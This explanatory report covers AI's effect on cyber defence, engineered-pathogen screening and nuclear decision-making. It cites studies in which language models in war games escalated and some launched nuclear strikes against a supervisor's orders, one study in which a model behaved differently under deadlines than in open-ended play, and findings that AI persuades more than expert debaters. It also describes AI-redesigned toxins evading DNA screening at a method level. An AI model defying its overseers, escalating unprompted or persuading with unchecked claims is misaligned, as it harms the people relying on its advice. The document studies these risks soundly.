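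The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Withholding them makes sense because a full description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial solution, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a digital fingerprint of each flaw, so that outsiders can check the details against the fingerprint once Anthropic publishes them.

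About five months into the project, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared the 202 repaired flaws in this ledger with Anthropic's headline count of 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and he still considers AI very useful for finding them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reports were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

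OpenAI reports much larger numbers for its programme, Daybreak. Its Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and 22 June 2026. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not say how many flaws the tool found in total or how serious the fixed ones were, so these figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. It also did not count installations.

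Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, in which security engineers check the AI's findings and bring maintainers finished repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 proposed changes after the first week, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Trail of Bits helps run the programme, but anyone can check this count because the changes are public. The numbers are small, but maintainers can evidently act within days when someone else has checked the findings and written the repairs.

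Companies can also fix flaws in their own code quickly. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explained that these customers did not have to wait for volunteers.

### What attackers gain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can find and exploit weaknesses. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold.

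Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had become too easy. Only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but a later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a model can become more dangerous under the same name.

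These networks are easier to attack than a well-run real one, because the model starts with access to the network and, as AISI notes, no defenders are trying to stop it. The security company Irregular instead tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

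Companies restrict access to their strongest models, which gives defenders a head start, though it may be short. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a later AISI comparison of the best restricted models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models were about four months behind on short tasks and about seven months on simulated networks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

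It is harder to say how much all this adds to catastrophic risk. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That figure measures how many people rely on the software, and an attack could disrupt all their lives without killing a large share of humanity.

### When the defender wins

A defender wins the race on a particular device if its owner installs the repair before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Suppose the maintainers release a repair on day R, and half of the remaining users install it every h days. If an attacker is ready on a later day, A, the share of devices still exposed is:

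2^(−(A − R)/h)

If the attacker is ready before the patch comes out, every device is exposed. The following example uses invented numbers for a flaw that affects 800 servers.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Repair released | Attacker ready | Half of remaining servers install every | Servers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | day 30 | day 90 | 20 days | 100 |
| Only defenders use AI | day 10 | day 90 | 20 days | 50 |
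| Both sides use AI | day 10 | day 50 | 20 days | 200 |
| Both sides use AI, and owners install faster | day 10 | day 50 | 10 days | 50 |

When both sides use AI, the maintainers release the fix three times as quickly, but twice as many servers are exposed. This is because the attacker gains 40 days and the maintainers only 20, while server owners install updates no faster than before.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying the patch, and releasing the patch sooner does not help against attackers who do this. If they are ready five days after the release, and half of the remaining unpatched servers install the patch every 20 days, 673 of the 800 are still exposed. Only faster installation would reduce that number. Slow installation is also why companies such as Anthropic usually wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish the details of a flaw.

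The best argument for defenders is that their gains accumulate. A repair protects everyone who installs it, for as long as they run the repaired code, and a developer can use AI to check new code before attackers see it. If developers repaired flaws faster than they created them, attackers would gradually have fewer flaws to find. Anthropic hopes that this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage.

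However, a developer whose AI finds no flaws may only have reached the limits of that AI, and an attacker with a better one could still find a way in. Mythos Preview, for example, found hundreds of flaws in a browser that Mozilla had recently searched with an earlier model.

The best argument that AI favours attackers is that they have less to do. They need only one flaw on one neglected device, and they don't have to keep the program working for other users or persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept a change. AI can therefore speed up most of an attacker's work, but defenders still have to wait for maintainers to accept fixes and for device owners to install them. At the maintainers' recent pace, clearing the current backlog of vulnerability reports would take years, while open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

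For the next few years, AI seems likely to favour attackers wherever people install updates slowly or nobody maintains the code any more. Defenders are better placed with browsers and phones that update themselves. Anthropic is optimistic about the long run, but it also says there are new risks in the present period, when flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly.

### Code that only AI can maintain

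Defenders could clear the backlog by letting AI do the remaining work. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. They could also let it confirm flaws, approve its own repairs and release them without anyone reading the code. An AI with that much access might also take actions that nobody authorised. Defenders would work much faster, but programmers would no longer learn how a program works by reviewing its repairs.

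After ten years of this, a company could end up like the hypothetical laboratory that can no longer screen DNA orders by hand. If the AI became unavailable, existing repairs would keep working, but nobody on the staff could safely fix the next serious flaw before an attacker exploited it.

An AI shutdown could leave defenders working by hand against attackers who still had capable AI. A government can make a company withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

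This future is not inevitable. Programmers have always had to maintain code written by strangers, and AI can make that easier by explaining old code or rewriting it in languages that prevent some common errors. The programmes described here have also not tested whether people could maintain the repaired code without AI. But AI already writes most of the code in some software. One of the seven finalists in DARPA's competition used AI to write over 90% of its system's code, and came fourth.

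A company can also depend on AI that it never chose. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security firms use its models on behalf of customers who have no direct access to them. A hospital might hire two such firms so that one could take over if the other failed, without realising that both relied on the same model. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the hospital could lose both services at the same time.

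Some protections would remain without AI. Anthropic advises organisations to make default settings safer, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records of network activity. People can maintain these measures themselves, and the measures do not depend on any one patch arriving in time.

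## AI as a defence against engineered pathogens

A vaccine is somewhat like a software patch, but it takes much longer to test, make and deliver. Defenders against an engineered pathogen therefore try to stop it before anyone needs a vaccine. They can refuse to make the DNA that an attacker orders and, if that fails, look for the first infections. After that, someone has to design a vaccine or drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to people.

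Edward You argues in Issues in Science and Technology that AI's help with biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. The published evidence that AI helps is much better for DNA screening than for any later stage of defence.

### How screening software goes wrong

*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to confirm that a DNA order is not dangerous, and identifies two kinds of mistake. The software can flag harmless DNA because it comes from a regulated organism, or it can pass dangerous DNA because it looks like nothing in the database. Staff who investigate flagged orders can correct the first mistake, but they may never look at an order the software has cleared.

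AI makes such missed orders more likely, as Gammack warned. A gene is an instruction for building a protein, and quite different proteins can fold into similar shapes and do similar jobs. Protein-design software can propose many of these alternative proteins, mostly for good purposes such as new medicines.

### The 2025 study of AI-redesigned toxins

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on the safety of AI in protein design. With the Nobel laureate David Baker, they used AI to produce altered versions of the gene for ricin, a plant toxin, and sent them to DNA companies to see whether their screening would flag them. Nearly all the altered versions passed, according to The Tech (2025).

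The researchers treated this as a zero-day, a security term for a flaw that the people responsible have had no time to fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with screening companies and biosecurity organisations to develop tests and fixes. The team made the flaw public only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

Wittmann and colleagues published the full study in Science on 2 October 2025. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they began with 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins and a few viral proteins, and used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 altered sequences. Another AI program, OpenFold, predicted each altered protein's shape, which gave a rough idea of whether it might still work. The team then sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

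The screening tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news account in which two of the four tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the altered proteins. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23%. Three of the developers then updated their software.

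Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the repair, while AIChE reports that about 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through. These figures seem to conflict, probably because the first covers every variant and the second covers only those that looked most likely to work. Many of the designs would probably not have folded into the right shape, and the tools generally did not flag those. Missing them does no harm, provided the prediction that they wouldn't work is correct.

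#### What happened in the laboratory

The team did all of this on computers and made none of the altered proteins, so they did not know whether any would have been toxic.

Several of the same researchers later tested part of this question, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). They found that a redesigned protein with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep its activity. They concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. Checking the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money.

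The original gap was therefore probably less dangerous than the detection rates suggest. But the laboratory study tested the tools available at the time, and an attacker would not need every design to work.

The repair has also held up fairly well. Horvitz tested the four repaired tools on short fragments in 2026. Two did well, and upgrades improved the other two. He still called for new methods of screening. Schneier expects AI's ability to create something deadly to improve faster than its ability to detect the components. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free automated screening system, also predicts that protein design will gradually undermine screening. It suggests that screening may still prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years.

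### Who has to screen

Accurate screening software only helps if DNA suppliers use it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

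It also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. It also does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out in comments reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but questioned whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

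Other countries matter too, because DNA companies sell across borders. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States.

An example with invented numbers shows why coverage matters so much. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, dangerous orders are spread evenly among suppliers, and the software catches 90% of those it checks. Screening then stops 72% of dangerous orders. Improving the software so that it catches 99% would raise the total to 79%. Getting every supplier to use the existing software instead would raise it to 90%.

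The first two figures would be too optimistic if an attacker knew which suppliers did not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) therefore calls for policies that keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen. Its targets for 2030 also include having more than 80% of companies screen and 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Few people are available to do this work; the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted fewer than 50 worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

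### Finding an outbreak early

Screening cannot stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Gronvall stresses that there are many other ways to alter a pathogen. The next protection is to detect the pathogen while few people are infected.

Sequencing machines read the genetic material in a sample, such as a patient's swab or a city's sewage. Software then compares the sequences with those of known organisms and looks for unfamiliar ones that are becoming more common. AI might recognise a dangerous pathogen that has no close relative in the database, or find signs that someone engineered it.

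There is little published evidence of how well AI defends against engineered pathogens. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If the claim is true, a hospital could keep using the model while its connection to outside AI services was down.

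AI can also help with the physical part of detection. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that designed proteins can capture and concentrate a pathogen from a sample, which makes it easier to find. It warns that someone could use similar design tools to create variants that evade existing tests.

Earlier detection is valuable because infections multiply. In an invented example, infections double every 5 days and the existing system notices the outbreak when 8,000 people have been infected. An AI system that raised the alarm 15 days earlier would do so at 1,000 infections. But if officials then spent 10 days confirming the result before acting, infections would reach 4,000.

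If a country tested one sample from each of 1,000 sites a day and the AI wrongly raised an alarm for 1 sample in 1,000, officials would have to investigate about one false alarm a day on average. The system would be useful only if enough trained people could follow up its warnings and somebody was taking samples where the outbreak began.

### From a design to a delivered dose

Researchers have designed proteins that bind to influenza viruses and to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid-19. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* presents such proteins as possible new treatments that would be especially useful in preparing for pandemics. Researchers must still test whether a protein that binds to a virus in a dish is safe in people and helps them recover.

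Vaccine design was a fast part of the response to covid-19. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a vaccine takes 30 days, trials take 150, and manufacture and delivery take 120, so people get the vaccine after 300 days. If AI makes design ten times faster, they get it after 273 days. If design takes as long as before but trials, manufacture and delivery take a quarter less time, they get it after about 233 days.

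AI could shorten vaccine trials and manufacturing a little by picking better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or by helping engineers run factories. It cannot make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. Researchers also have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often and whether any of them develop side effects.

An outbreak can move faster than any of these schedules. If it started with 100 infections, doubled every 5 days and nothing slowed it, it would reach everyone in the world in about 130 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but other measures would still have to hold the disease back until a vaccine arrived on day 273. Isolation, masks and prepared hospitals can do some of that. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on hospital preparedness and vaccine research, both of which would also help against natural pandemics.

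Fast design is more useful before an outbreak, when researchers have time to develop and test vaccines against whole families of viruses. They would then have less to do in an emergency, though factories would still have to make the doses.

### Does AI help unskilled attackers?

AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder. That does not establish that they can help a beginner carry out the procedures.

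*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing how well novices performed practical laboratory work with and without help from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It was the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently.

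The trial showed no significant difference on its main measure, but the interval around the estimated effect was wide, so it did not rule out a useful amount of help from AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5 out of 100 novices in each group finished the work, the data would be compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about 70% or more than tripling it.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and, according to Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. The result is therefore less reassuring about newer models, because a more accurate model would remove one of the obstacles.

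Some AI companies set biological thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Outside review is useful because a company that decides whether its model has reached a threshold is judging its own product. Anthropic let SecureBio examine the unredacted chemical and biological part of its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

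Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that the makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans. The model then performed poorly on proteins from those viruses. Gavi adds that developers will need to test and strengthen such precautions as the tools improve.

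### The balance between attack and defence

Laboratory work slows attackers as well as defenders, and AI protein design does not remove any stage of that work. Gavi points out that someone has to turn a digital design into genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and that each stage gives others a chance to reduce the risk.

There also seem to be very few attackers. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, though a company can count only the attempts it notices. Ticong reports that Endy worries more about secret state programmes, and a state that makes its own DNA does not need to order it from a company.

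Once a contagious pathogen is released, it spreads by copying itself, so the attacker has no slow work left to do. Defenders still have to do most of theirs, including proving that a vaccine or drug is safe and manufacturing billions of doses. Using AI to design vaccines and drugs faster does little to shorten these steps.

Defenders therefore have their best opportunity before a pathogen is released. The repaired software catches most of the redesigned sequences that matter, but the rules still don't cover many buyers and suppliers, and this is now the main weakness at that stage. If AI advice becomes more accurate while trials and manufacture stay as slow as they are, the balance will probably shift towards attackers. Governments could counter much of that shift without waiting for better AI, by requiring every supplier to screen and by preparing vaccines and factories in advance.

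### Protections that would outlast the AI

A vaccine designed with AI does not need AI to work. Factories can keep making it from the same recipe, and vaccinated people stay protected until their immunity fades. Screening and detection, however, have to examine every new order or sample, so if AI does the examining, they depend on it for as long as they operate.

| Protection | What AI does | What happens if the AI stops |
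|---|---|---|
| Vaccine or drug designed with AI | Proposes the design | Factories can keep making it |
| Database search of DNA orders | Produces test cases that expose gaps | The search continues, but developers lose a way to find new gaps |
| Screening that uses AI to predict what a sequence does | Judges every order | Suppliers hold orders or use a weaker check |
| AI detection of unfamiliar pathogens | Examines every sample | Laboratories look for known pathogens and unusual illness |

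The 2025 repair was useful partly because suppliers could keep using the improved software without the AI models that had exposed its weaknesses. If redesigned proteins eventually make database comparison too unreliable, suppliers may have to use AI to judge what each sequence does. Screening would then depend on AI, as the hypothetical laboratory's safeguard does. That dependence is a reason to prefer a protection that runs without AI when it works equally well. If suppliers all adopted the same AI, they could also all miss the same dangerous order, which would be a common-cause failure.

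The American rule for benchtop DNA synthesisers addresses part of this problem by generally requiring a machine to stop when it loses contact with its screening software. An outage then delays research instead of letting unchecked DNA through. This protects the public only while regulators resist pressure to relax the rule during a long outage.

Even a vaccine can leave people dependent on AI if the pathogen changes. Factories could keep making the old version, but someone would have to design a new one. If AI had designed vaccines for twenty years, a government would need to know whether any of its scientists still could.

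## AI in nuclear warning, crisis advice and arms agreements

Screening can stop people from making a dangerous pathogen, and vaccines can protect people if one is made. Governments have no comparable protection against a large nuclear attack, so safety depends mainly on leaders deciding not to launch one. AI might help them by distinguishing real attacks from false alarms, advising them in a crisis, and making it easier to negotiate arms agreements and verify compliance. Researchers cannot stage a nuclear crisis to test these uses, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and much smaller disputes.

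### Reading a missile warning

A missile warning starts with a satellite sensor that records heat or light. Software checks whether the signal looks like a launch. An officer on duty decides whether to trust the result and reports to commanders, who compare the warning with other sources such as radar. A leader may then have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

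On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. It reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, suspected a false alarm. He broke protocol by not passing the warning up the chain of command immediately. He waited for other evidence of an attack, and none came.

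Petrov had no better view of the sky than the software, but he knew things that it did not take into account. He later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He also thought the satellite warning needed confirmation from another source. He may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning, but he did stop the error from reaching them as a confirmed attack.

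AI might have prevented the alarm, since software trained on enough satellite images could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the optimistic view that better and earlier warning would give leaders more time to think. It also describes the worry that automated systems act so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people can step in. Training these systems is also difficult, because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack and developers would have to rely on missile tests and simulations.

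Even a very good system would leave officers with a hard judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises one false alarm a year and that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. About 1 alarm in 1,000 is then real. If AI removes 99% of the false alarms, about 1 alarm in 11 is real. The next alarm is still probably false, but officers who have gone decades without an alarm may be much more willing to believe it. If officers used to stop 99 of every 100 false alarms, one per century reached the country's leaders. If they now pass on whatever the AI reports, one false alarm per century still reaches the leaders, so the AI has not made anyone safer from false alarms.

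AI could also weaken the kind of cross-check that Petrov waited for. In another invented example, satellites and radar each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would raise one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. If a single AI interpreted both sets of data, and made a mistake affecting both on 1 day in 10,000, the two sources would falsely agree about once every 27 years. The officer would then see what looked like independent confirmation.

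### What human control covers

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

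*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

The US-China statement concerns the final decision and does not mention the information behind it. US policy under Biden went further, calling for a human "in the loop" for informing decisions on nuclear use as well as for executing them (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). But an official who merely forwarded an AI's summary might still satisfy that rule.

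The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system shows that a human decision can be a weak safeguard. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. That official would still have had to launch the missiles, but he would have had few ways to check whether the sensors were right, and a technical fault could have given him launch authority by mistake.

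A president with a staff and a telephone is much better placed, but can face a version of the same problem. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 intelligence reports during a crisis and passes on 20. The president can question those 20 but does not know what the other 9,980 contained. If one of them explained that the opponent's missile movements were part of a planned exercise, the president might make the decision personally and carefully, and still respond to an attack that was not coming. Aides could prevent this by reading some of the original reports, if they still had the access, skill and time.

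Armed forces already use AI to prepare information for commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the United States uses it to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. The paper also notes that there is little research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, among military users.

Governments may also have a reason to reduce human control deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. They found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective if an automated system would carry it out, though the results were inconsistent. A leader who wanted to frighten an opponent could therefore gain by giving up control, even though this would make accidental war more likely.

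### Recommendations in simulated crises

An AI adviser would take in reports, estimate what the opponent intends, list the options and recommend one. It could misjudge the opponent, leave out a good option or recommend force too readily. Researchers have mainly used war games to look for the last of these errors.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The experiment tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with the same model running every nation in a game. Each game started with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each nation could choose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear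 weapons.

Those models are now obsolete, but the problem persisted in later ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models. These models also behaved catastrophically without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning were no safer.

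Elbaum and Panter were more optimistic in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They repeated the peaceful version of the first experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score per nation was 6.37. It fell by 48% when they turned down the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When they instead asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting, the score fell by 57% and there were no nuclear attacks.

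They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results suggest that much of the escalation came from careless set-up. But the score did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so an adviser that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. And if a few dozen words can make a model calmer, someone else can also make it more aggressive by changing the instructions.

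Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer, harsher games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some lasting 40 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

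Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents worsened an already extreme choice. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit.

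That change matters because a government might test an AI adviser under calm conditions and then rely on it in an emergency. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. He also gave the imaginary leaders personalities, including one with a taste for risk, and every game ended with a winner. If the models were playing to win, their choices may not reflect how they would advise a real president.

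Jensen and colleagues took a simpler approach, using 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to choose a course of action, and put every question to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

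This looks much more reassuring than Payne's result, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of such games. The rest probably reflects the difference between giving one recommendation and fighting a contest to the end.

Models also gave inconsistent advice on the benchmark, which would be a problem even for a leader who wanted an aggressive adviser. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though real differences in nuclear policy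 may explain some of this gap. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate at which DeepSeek chose a nuclear option by 8 percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format did not allow conditional offers or requests for more information. These percentages therefore don't show that AI gives worse advice than a tired general. But a leader who has asked the AI only once cannot know whether it would give the same advice a second time.

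### Forecasting what an opponent will do

AI has a stronger record at forecasting ordinary world events. *Save 2050* (2026) reports that AI systems now consistently beat the public in forecasting tournaments and roughly match active human forecasters. The paper proposes a worldwide prediction system and relies on other people's results, so it is not neutral evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a projection that language models would match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, around late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection extended the recent trend in a straight line.

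Some tests overstate the models' abilities. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) warns that a model may have learned an event's outcome from its training data, and that telling it to pretend otherwise does not reliably solve the problem. Tournaments that use questions nobody can yet answer avoid this.

A good forecasting record would still be only partial evidence of how well a forecaster can predict the outcome of nuclear crises, because there are too few crises to score those predictions. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of nuclear use in each crisis at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is about an 82% chance that 20 crises will pass without nuclear use, an outcome consistent with both estimates.

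In one of Payne's 12-turn games, Claude held a commanding lead one turn before the end. In its written assessment, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted well from past behaviour in the open-ended games, but the deadline changed how GPT-5.2 behaved.

Still, an AI forecaster could help a leader who is too sure of one interpretation, by offering several others and the evidence for each. It doesn't have to forecast better than the leader to be useful in this way, as long as the leader compares its forecast with ones that people made independently.

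### An adviser that is good at persuading

Leaders are unlikely to weigh AI advice properly if the AI can persuade them to accept even bad advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured AI's persuasiveness in a study of almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

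The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, while AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

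AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered much less, and whether participants felt that their partner had lied or invented things was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

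A leader could therefore finish a conversation with an AI feeling well informed, without noticing how much of their resulting judgement was based on unchecked claims. This would be an unrecognised dependence even if the leader had the final say and believed the decision was their own.

The experiment differed from a real crisis. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. Officials with their own expertise might be harder to persuade. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That fading would help little in a nuclear crisis, where a leader may act within the hour.

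### Negotiating and checking agreements

AI could also make such crises less likely by helping states reach agreements beforehand. As a mediator, it could ask each side what it wants, look for a trade and propose terms. For example, if one government cared most about the number of warheads and the other about intrusive inspections, each might give way on the issue that mattered less to it. But the AI could misunderstand those priorities, or believe a government that misrepresented them.

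*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares AI with novice human mediators. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trades. It may also have helped people find deals that benefited both sides, but that result was only marginally significant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents an AI that interviews both sides privately before they meet, and tests it on a dispute between roommates.

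Governments are much harder to help than roommates because they keep their real limits secret, answer to parliaments and generals, and would worry about who built the mediator. These experiments therefore support using AI to prepare negotiators and suggest trades, but they provide little evidence about whether two nuclear powers would accept its proposals.

States that make an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it. This problem is pressing because, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the expiry of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia has left no nuclear arms control agreement in force. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead must confirm that it is real without learning how it works.

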